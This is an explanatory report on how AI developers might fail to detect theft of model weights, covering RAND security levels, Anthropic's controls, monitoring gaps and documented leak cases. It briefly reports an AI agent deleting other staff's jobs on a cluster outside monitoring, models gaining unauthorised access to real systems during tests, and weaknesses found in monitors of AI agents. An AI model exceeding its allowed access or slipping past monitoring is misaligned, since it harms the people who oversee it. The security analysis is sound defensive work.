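# Why an AI developer might never learn its weights were stolen

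## What does it mean to steal a model's weights, and who could do it?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns a user's words into numbers, puts these through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the model's answers are good. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, therefore treats weights as the core intellectual property of the systems that use them.

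Stealing a model's weights means copying the files that hold them without the owner's permission. The thief usually also moves the copy out of the owner's network or premises, which is called exfiltration. The thief may be a criminal, a competitor, an employee or a state. A model that copies itself out of its developer's control is a separate problem. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model, and the owner may never find out about the theft because the original files stay where they were.

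### What the thief copies

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That is a lot of data to send out of a guarded network, but it fits on a pocket-sized drive.

To run the model, the holder must load the weights into the memory of accelerator chips, the processors used for AI in data centres. If each chip holds a hundred gigabytes, two terabytes of weights fill twenty chips, and the model needs some further memory for each conversation. The holder also needs a program that arranges the numbers into the right layers, which a thief could steal with the weights or, with enough skill, write from scratch. Twenty chips are far fewer than the many thousands used to train such a model, though they could serve only a limited number of users. The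 US telecommunications agency NTIA, writing about models whose developers publish the weights, notes that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, and that a model running on the user's own machines is harder to monitor than one reached through the developer's website or programming interface. A stolen copy also runs on the holder's own machines, without an account with the developer or a connection to its servers.

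Besides stealing an AI company's weights, a rival can gain from a leaked recipe, meaning the training methods, data choices and design know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) stresses that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival with the recipe must still pay to train a model, while one with the weights already has the finished product. Weights are also easier to guard than know-how because they are a definite set of files, which a developer can keep in a few places while controlling who can access them.

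A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. A company will notice if a truck or a prototype is missing, but a model whose weights have been copied goes on answering customers at the same speed and with the same quality. An incident at Anthropic that did not involve theft shows how much detection can depend on something going missing. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) retells how an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the company's automated monitoring, and one of the agent's helper programs deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, and they would not have had that reason to look if the agents had only read files.

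### Four states of knowledge

A developer's position depends on whether anyone has copied the weights and on what evidence has reached the developer. Four combinations of these matter.

| State | Has anyone copied the weights? | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | No | No evidence of theft |
| Undetected theft | Yes | No knowledge of the theft |
| Suspected theft | Perhaps | Some evidence, too little to confirm a theft or rule it out |
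| Confirmed theft | Yes | Evidence strong enough to settle the matter |

To the developer, an undetected theft looks the same as no theft: the files are still in place, no alarms have gone off and the staff have nothing to report. A developer that says "our weights have not been stolen" can therefore mean only that it knows of no theft, unless it has reason to think it would have noticed one.

People in the industry have apparently assumed that a stolen model would appear in public. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story that Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI had heard from an insider, about a security official at an AI lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The Gladstone team was perplexed that anyone would expect a thief to advertise. The story is third-hand and names no lab, so it is weak evidence of how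 common the attitude was. The absence of a similar model counts against a theft that the thief then made public, but a state that wanted the model for its own intelligence service would have no reason to enter it in a public ranking.

A developer can learn of a theft in three ways. The first is its own monitoring, which records who opened which files, how much data left the network, and which logins looked odd. Monitoring can catch a theft under way. The second is a downstream signal, meaning evidence that appears outside the developer's systems after the copy exists, such as a rival model with the same unusual behaviors as the stolen one. The third is a tip from someone who knows about the theft. An accomplice may confess, a defector may bring documents, or a friendly intelligence service with a well-placed source may choose to pass on a warning, perhaps even before the thief has finished.

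These channels mostly give a company reason to suspect theft, not proof of it. An odd login can have an innocent cause, a similar model can have a legitimate origin, and a defector can be mistaken or lying. Several pieces of evidence together may confirm a theft, but ruling one out is harder. If an investigator finds that a strange transfer was a routine backup, that explains the transfer, but the company still has neither evidence of theft nor proof that none took place.

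### Attackers and security levels

How much a developer should worry about an undetected theft depends on who might attempt one. The usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND and the security firm Pattern Labs. It sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity" and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for developers defending against them. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals after money to state operations with very large resources, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the study. The study lists 38 distinct ways of getting at the weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

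A developer's security level describes the strongest attacker its protection can withstand. At SL3, it can keep out organised cybercriminals and other groups without state backing. SL4 and SL5 are the levels for state-backed attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the top level into concrete requirements, defines SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise may run years ahead of what is publicly known. Priority matters because an intelligence service that gives a target a small team and a few weeks is a weaker attacker than the same service when its government has made that target a top priority. A developer whose models grow more valuable may therefore face a stronger attacker even if its adversaries stay the same.

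The scale grades how hard the weights are to steal, so it doesn't directly measure how likely the developer is to notice a theft. An attacker good enough to get past the defences may also be good enough to leave few traces, but that has to be argued separately. An attacker's tier can also change, since better tools can lift a small group to a higher one. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in September 2026. Breaking into a company doesn't by itself give access to its weights, but most readers would not picture three people with a commercial AI model as a serious threat to a leading AI developer.

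States can also work through a developer's own staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes how companies are preparing for this. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it has been a target of people seeking jobs under false identities and expects this to continue, and that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. It has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor insider risks. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices.

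### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both sit at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest retelling. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has looked closely at how the two developers protect themselves. In her judgment they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that level is well below what a developer needs against a highly capable state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the dangers of AI, and that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI,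 Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

According to Faisal, Anthropic objected to the way the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair up to a point, because an outside assessor can miss a control that works. But an outside assessor can also miss a weakness. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company responded to it immediately. The month before, OpenAI had told the *Financial Times*, in a statement that Constantin reproduces, that it treats protecting its technology as a matter of national importance. The statement does not establish how well OpenAI protects it.

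The rating would rest on thin support if it stood alone. For Anthropic it does not, because the company's own account of its defences points the same way. Anthropic protects its more capable models under a standard it calls ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3". The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the scale is Anthropic's own and also covers safeguards against misuse by customers. In the February 2026 risk report Anthropic set out whom the standard is meant to stop: cybercriminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and most other attackers without a state behind them. It also set out whom the standard is not meant to stop:

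- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with novel chains of attack or by compromising an insider;
- a small number of non-state groups, about ten, with state-level resources or backing and the ability to build attacks on "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about;
- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic defines the last group, sophisticated insiders, as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anyone in such a position qualifies, even without special cunning. Anthropic has controls against misuse of that position, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights, but it does not count on them to stop such a person.

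The August 2026 risk report kept this scope, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, yet meets the higher bar. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the company's reasons for expecting the problem to grow. New computing capacity comes online at suppliers whose security varies. AI models, which attackers can use, improve faster than defences do. Stealing the weights also becomes comparatively more attractive as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, by checking customers more strictly or by making distillation (training a rival model on the model's answers) harder. Anthropic deserves some credit for writing this down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the candour useful but the position unacceptable, because the company now has an internal model more capable than those it sells, and he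 thinks its theft would be extremely bad.

According to Mehta, Rosen's list of ways to improve protection includes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive material, all of which could slow a company's research. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that a capable state that made these weights a priority would have a realistic chance of getting them, though none of the assessments includes a finding that one has done so.

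### What a thief would hold

The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), points out that companies spend billions of dollars developing these models, and that a thief could run them without some of the developer's safety mechanisms and without any of its oversight. Some safeguards are built into the weights, but many are outside them, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, checks on who the customer is, and staff who review suspicious use. A thief who copies only the weights leaves these outside safeguards behind. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers by invitation only, and the two differ in how much the classifiers block. Someone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model's.

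Other safeguards are trained into the weights, as a tendency to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy keeps these safeguards, but they give limited protection because whoever holds the copy can train the model further until the tendency is gone. Anyone can do the same to a model with published weights, and CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that such models are easier to manipulate for that reason.

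A developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several of its models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, because the contractors never had the weights and the models were still running on machines where the company could refuse the key. It would have no such control over a copied file. A developer that discovers a theft can close the route the thief used, warn its government and prepare for the model to turn up in hostile hands, but the thief goes on using the copy in the meantime. Until the developer detects the theft, it has no particular reason to take any of these steps.

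## Why might the developer's own monitoring miss a theft?

A developer monitors its weights by recording activity around them and looking for anything unusual. It can miss a theft if the copying wasn't recorded or if the record looks like ordinary work. Much of the public evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which has published a list of its controls and disclosed several of its own failures.

### What the records show

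Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes central logging of security events, automatic alerts for suspicious activity and continuous network monitoring. It also lists six kinds of attack to prepare for: through employees' devices, through suppliers, by physical intrusion, through cloud services, by turning limited access into wider access, and by moving the data out. Each kind of record helps with only some of these attacks.

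Network records show how much data leaves a system, when it leaves, and where it goes, so they can reveal a large transfer to an unfamiliar address. They don't cover a copy that somebody carries out of the building or one made on another company's network.

Access records show who opened which files and with whose approval. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. These steps document the access well, but the record is poor evidence of why the employee wanted it. An engineer who opens the weights to steal them may produce the same entry as one who opens them to fix a fault. If an outsider takes over an employee's account, the outsider's access is recorded under the employee's name.

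Device records cover the laptops and phones that the company manages. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on such devices, which keeps out a lot of malicious software. But if an attacker has compromised a supplier, harmful code may arrive inside an approved program. Equipment the company doesn't manage, such as a listening device in an office, produces no entries in these records. In 2024, Anthropic planned regular physical sweeps for such equipment, according to the page where it tracks changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

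Cloud storage records show when someone creates, copies or moves a file in the developer's accounts. But the cloud provider runs the underlying machines, and if its staff copied the weights directly from the hardware, the copy might not appear in those records.

These records must also survive until somebody looks at them. An intruder with enough control over a system may be able to delete its logs, and companies routinely delete old logs themselves. In other cases, no record was ever made. After the AI agent described earlier deleted other people's jobs, Anthropic concluded that it had probably meant to delete only its own. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

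### Ten controls and their purposes

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls that protect the company's weights. The August edition has the same ten.

| Control | Purpose, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Make moving the weights out slower and easier to detect |
| A second employee's approval for access | Make it harder to reach the weights by compromising one person or account |
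| Only approved software on employees' devices | Block malicious code however it arrives |
| Hardware security keys | Reduce the theft of logins through fake login pages |
| Only approved company devices may log in | Keep other devices out of systems that contain weights |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Shorten the time in which a stolen login is useful |
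| Separation of networks | Keep an intruder in a less sensitive system from moving to a more sensitive one |
| Central security monitoring | Identify suspicious patterns quickly |
| Rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations | Make stolen logins useless on an attacker's own machines |

Going by these descriptions, eight of the controls serve to block or hinder an attack, and only the bandwidth limits and central monitoring serve to reveal one. These roles overlap somewhat, since a blocked attempt can set off an alarm, and Anthropic notes that two-person approval also helps detection by leaving less activity to watch. But if an attacker gets past the blocking controls unnoticed, the company depends heavily on the bandwidth limits and monitoring.

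Anthropic does not disclose everything about how well the ten controls work. In February it marked a redaction in its description of two-person approval. It later redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The secrecy is reasonable because a public list of weak points would help a thief, but it prevents outside readers from knowing whether the bandwidth limits have known exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, so some of the controls had exceptions then.

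### Why a bandwidth limit makes theft visible

A bandwidth limit caps how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because weights are very large, a limit can make copying them take long enough for the company to notice. It would hardly delay the theft of most other secrets, which are small.

The time needed is the size of the file divided by the speed. Two terabytes, the size of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, is 16 trillion bits. Moving it takes

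- about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second;
- about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second;
- about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

Suppose the company's monitoring has a 1% chance of catching the transfer on any given day, independent of the other days. It would catch a 44-hour transfer about 2% of the time and a 185-day transfer about 84% of the time. But if the monitoring doesn't cover the thief's route, it won't catch the transfer no matter how long it takes.

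A tight limit also requires the company to know what normally leaves each system. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes as plain text, so two terabytes equals about 330 million such answers. An employee's laptop has no ordinary reason to send that much. Servers that answer customers around the clock may send a great deal, and a cap low enough to stop a thief could also interrupt the service. Anthropic found that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection in other ways.

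In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It expected them to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights out before someone noticed. It has given no figure, so the public cannot tell whether a thief would need hours or months to take them.

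The limits apply only to data that leaves a network where the company enforces them. They don't slow down a person who walks out with a storage device or reads the weights directly from a machine in a data centre. They may not cover a copy made inside the network of a cloud provider that already holds the weights. The developer also has to send complete copies to the data centres that run its model, and a theft during one of these approved deliveries would involve a transfer the company expects. The limits also offer little protection against a leaked recipe, which involves far less data. Anthropic has said that it may eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. This would prevent theft over the internet but not by people who can reach the machines.

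### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly through Anthropic. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, infers from the many regions where these clouds offer Claude that many of their data centres hold copies of the weights. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had committed to being highly protected against corporate espionage teams, among others. Habryka argues that it could not keep this commitment if the team belonged to one of its own cloud providers. With a senior executive's backing, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He also thinks it unlikely that Anthropic has its own cameras in these buildings,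 or records that the provider could not alter, to show who had been at the machines.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including the clouds. He added that he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to a change Anthropic made to the policy in May 2025. Before then, Anthropic explains, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company promised to withstand. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

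The argument then moved to who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he consulted took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic, and expected 50 to 100 of them to be sophisticated. He estimated that the total would be 2,000 to 3,000 if the term also covered cloud provider staff with access to the machines. Clinton's colleague Holden Karnofsky considered the broader reading natural, because people with authorised access pose similar security problems whoever employs them, but he disputed the numbers. He had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had that. He said he didn't know why the policy instead referred to access to "systems that process model weights". The ambiguity remains in the February 2026 risk report, which uses the same wording.

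Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. Habryka put the chance at about 6% that any of the three would consider it worth attempting within a year. Their doubts are reasonable, since a company caught stealing would face prosecution and lose customers. But a foreign intelligence service could recruit a technician at a cloud provider without the executives knowing. One technician could do less than a team with an executive's support, and Karnofsky guessed that people who can only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

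Detecting a theft depends more on who has the records than on who counts as an insider. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls, including audit logs, approval of access and protection against their own insiders, so a careful provider could catch a thief on its staff. But Anthropic would be relying on the provider to notice the theft and report it, and outsiders cannot check how much of the providers' records Anthropic can see for itself.

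### When a control fails without an alarm

A company may take a lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong, when in fact the alerts have stopped working. This happened at Anthropic for eleven months, in a system unrelated to protecting weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

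A setting intended only for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached the staff who review such cases. Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap existed, without having considered these platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the conversations. An AI model checked everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A company that discovered a similar gap in its access records might have no comparable evidence to review, because copying a file doesn't produce a transcript. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood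 of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Partial coverage can have a similar effect. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for harmful behavior by AI agents inside the company, but they check only 0.2% of the items in one category of traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all occurred in that category. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. These gaps show that a developer with an extensive monitoring programme can leave large parts of its activity unexamined. Monitoring of weight access may not have the same gaps, because these monitors are meant to detect misbehaving AI rather than thieves.

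Anthropic has also learned of serious problems from outside. The Next Web reports that it discovered the contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice these until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office asked what period and types of test the review's 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

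## How did the known leaks and insider thefts of AI models come to light?

Several leaks and thefts at AI companies have become public since 2022, and in most cases we know who noticed and how. Only three of the eight cases discussed here involve weights. The others involve design documents, internal discussions or unauthorised access to a model, but they are still evidence of how companies find out that something has left their control.

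### Weights that appeared online

NovelAI sells a service that generates stories and images. In October 2022 an intruder got into its code repositories and took its software and the weights of its image model. The company dated the breach to 6 October, and strangers were sharing the files online almost immediately, so the theft probably stayed secret for a few days at most. It is unclear whether NovelAI's staff or the people downloading the files noticed first.

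NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, then tried to get the copies removed. On 12 November it sent Google a takedown notice, reproduced in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, about an online notebook that was distributing leaked checkpoints (saved sets of weights). In a complaint to the code-hosting site GitHub, Anlatan wrote that it had now caught the same user distributing its model and development code twice. Such efforts rarely keep up with the copying. The Decoder reported that after Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in 2026, users made more than 8,000 copies on GitHub despite mass takedowns.

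In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that somebody filed a request on Meta's own GitHub page asking the company to add it. The source was probably someone with approved access, not an intruder. Meta's monitoring could hardly have caught the leak, because Meta had invited approved researchers to download the weights.

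The French developer Mistral lost a model in a similar way. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded it to public sites under the name "miqu". According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most tests by users, and it came second only to GPT-4 in one benchmark. Some users suspected that Mistral had made it. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had finished the model's main training in late September 2023, so the employee could have held the copy for about four months at most.

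Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A developer can use a watermark to identify which customer received a particular copy. Mensch knew that the leaker worked for a customer, but he did not say whether he had learned this from the watermark. Either way, Mistral could examine the leaked copy only after it appeared publicly. If the employee had kept the file private, Mistral would have had no suspect copy to check for a watermark.

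### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented of the insider thefts because it went to trial. Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about the design of the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. The charges against him did not concern weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

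On his work laptop, Ding copied material from internal documents into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that this removed details such as the author's identifier and the original folder, which Google's software relied on to flag suspicious uploads. Ding's first batch consisted of 129 files. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports that Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, and that another system logs about three trillion data points.

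Google's monitoring did not detect any of Ding's uploads until early December 2023, when he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account while he was in China. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he wanted to poach colleagues for a new job. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted all of Google's non-public information. Fuller closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

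By then Ding had founded a company in China. On 24 November he had pitched it to investors in Beijing, with a slide claiming that his team had developed Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade it". In late December somebody outside Google, whose identity is not public, told Google about the presentation. Google suspended Ding's access about an hour later and searched the history of his network activity. On 29 December, nineteen months after the first upload, it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Ding had already resigned and had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

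Google's logs had contained evidence of the uploads all along, but the company had apparently not searched them for Ding's earlier activity, even while investigating him on 8 December.

Another control failed in the same weeks. Google compares where employees log in with where they scan their badges, and an impossible combination should alert the security team. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his California office on three days, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats in this case "horrific".

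On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters reported that the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit China's government. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one day less than a year. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

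A full investigation and a trial did not establish how much anyone gained from the theft. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. A defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them.

### A log review at xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, discovered an alleged theft through its own monitoring. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li, the company alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage of his own on 25 July 2025. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. On 11 August xAI's staff found the transfer during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect exfiltration. Seventeen days had passed.

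According to the complaint, Li tried to hide the copying by renaming and compressing the files and by deleting his browser history and system logs. xAI says he admitted this in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. These are one side's allegations in a civil suit. If they are accurate, the concealment failed because enough of the security software's logs survived, which is a good reason to keep such logs where employees cannot delete them.

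xAI knew that files had left, but it had trouble finding out what had happened to them afterwards. It alleges that Li changed the password to the main storage account on the day he received its demand letter, and later said he could not remember the new one. Its investigators also found accounts he had not disclosed. xAI sued OpenAI separately, but a judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 without allowing another amended complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

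Google and xAI had both relied on signed statements from their employees. Ding's affidavit was false. xAI says Li falsely certified on his last day that he had returned all company material, and that the certificate persuaded it to let him leave without further investigation. An employee already risking prosecution has little reason to hesitate over signing a false statement, so such a document is weak evidence that nothing was taken.

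### Intrusions and unauthorised access

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff about the breach in April 2023. It did not inform the public or the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024, but did not report how OpenAI had discovered it or how long the hacker had access.

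In 2025 an xAI employee left a working key to the company's models in a public code repository. The security firm GitGuardian, which scans public code for such mistakes, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the key gave access to several unreleased Grok models. GitGuardian had sent the employee an automatic alert in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April, when the firm contacted xAI's security team directly. Someone who found the key could not have copied the models' weights but could have queried the models, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

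A tip in April 2026 revealed that contractors had used Claude Mythos Preview, but they had no access to its weights. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that a leak of some kind had been nearly inevitable because Anthropic had officially given about 40 companies access to the model, which he thought probably meant thousands of people. Far fewer people can normally access a model's weights, but Lindner's reasoning applies to LLaMA and miqu, whose developers had given the weights to outsiders.

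### How the cases surfaced

| Case | What was taken or accessed | By whom | Time before discovery | What revealed it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and source code | Unidentified intruder | Probably days | Files shared online | Unclear |
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of its technology | Hacker, thought to be a private individual | Not public | Not public | Not public |
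| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Probably someone with approved access | About a week at most | Public download link | Users of 4chan |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Design documents | Employee | 19 months | Tip about his pitch to investors | Unnamed outsider |
| miqu, 2024 | Weights | A customer's employee | Four months at most | Upload to public sites | Online users |
| xAI key, 2025 | Possible access to unreleased models | No known user | About two months until xAI's security team knew | Scan of public code | GitGuardian |
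| Li at xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential files | Employee | 17 days | Routine log review | xAI |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Contractors | About two weeks | A tip | Whoever sent the tip |

The three cases that involve weights surfaced because somebody put the model online. In three others, an outsider alerted the company. Only xAI clearly caught a case through its own monitoring, by reviewing its logs, though Google partly succeeded by detecting Ding's last uploads. The OpenAI breach cannot be classified.

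Personal mistakes did much to expose these cases. Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to a room of investors, and the xAI employee published the key by accident. Ding and Li were both leaving for new jobs, but neither man's resignation exposed him. Ding gave notice on 26 December, and Google searched his upload history only after the tip arrived.

The table shows only one clear success for monitoring in eight cases, which probably understates how well it works. Companies have little reason to announce a theft that they stopped or settled quietly. If a developer catches an employee copying files, recovers the files and fires the employee without suing, the case may never become public. The public knows about Li because xAI sued him, and about the OpenAI breach because a newspaper found out more than a year later. With only eight cases, one more like Li's would also noticeably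 change the proportions.

### The thieves who are missing

The table also leaves out every theft that nobody has discovered. This selection effect means that the known cases overrepresent thieves who are easy to expose. Someone who copies a model's weights, publishes nothing, stays in the same job and tells nobody avoids most of the ways these eight cases came to light.

Ding was not nearly that careful. The judge concluded from the trial evidence that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Eftimiades, who tracks Chinese economic espionage, said that other cases show similar but less blatant behaviour. Google still needed nineteen months and an outsider's help to uncover what Ding had done. If he had taken the same files without relying on them to promote a company, there would have been no presentation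 for anyone to report.

A list of known cases can be badly misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten people steal models. Four publish what they took, so their thefts become known. The other six keep quiet, and each has a 10% chance of being exposed. On average, 4.6 cases become known, and publishers account for 87% of them, although they are only 40% of the thieves. If sixty people kept quiet instead of six, each with a 1% chance of exposure, the average would still be 4.6 known cases, with the same proportion of publishers. A reader who sees only the known cases can't tell whether six thieves kept quiet or sixty.

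The table therefore cannot be used to estimate how many thefts have happened, or what share of them monitoring catches. It is also weak evidence of how often states steal weights. Nobody has publicly shown that a state was behind any of the eight cases, but a capable intelligence service is the thief most likely to avoid publicity and careless mistakes.

The times before discovery are similarly misleading because they come only from cases that have already surfaced, which leaves out the longest delays. If an employee began copying files in June 2025 and went unnoticed for as long as Ding did, the employer would not find out until January 2027.

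## If a rival's model resembles yours, was it stolen, distilled or built independently?

If a thief builds a product on stolen weights, the developer can examine that product, which may answer questions much as the original model does. But competing models often resemble each other, usually for reasons other than stolen weights. A developer that notices a resemblance has to consider whether the rival copied the weights, trained on the original model's answers (distillation), obtained a leaked recipe, or arrived at a similar model by using similar data and methods (convergent training).

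### How each explanation produces a likeness

A rival that runs stolen weights is running the developer's own model, so at first nearly everything matches. The copy has the same architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) and normally the same tokenizer, the table used to split text into the units a model processes. It makes the same mistakes and identifies itself by the same name. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every unit that could come next, and the copy's probabilities equal the original's apart from small rounding differences. The thief can change the copy's name and style with fairly little effort through further training, but replacing the architecture or tokenizer takes far more work.

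In distillation, the rival collects answers from the developer's model and trains its own model to imitate them. The new model can pick up whatever the answers show, including phrasing, ways of working through a problem, some mistakes and sometimes the original model's name. There is no particular reason for the two models to share an architecture or tokenizer, because the rival receives the answers as ordinary text. The new model's probabilities may move closer to the original's on the kinds of question it trained on, but a close match on unrelated text would be surprising. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to a distilled model.

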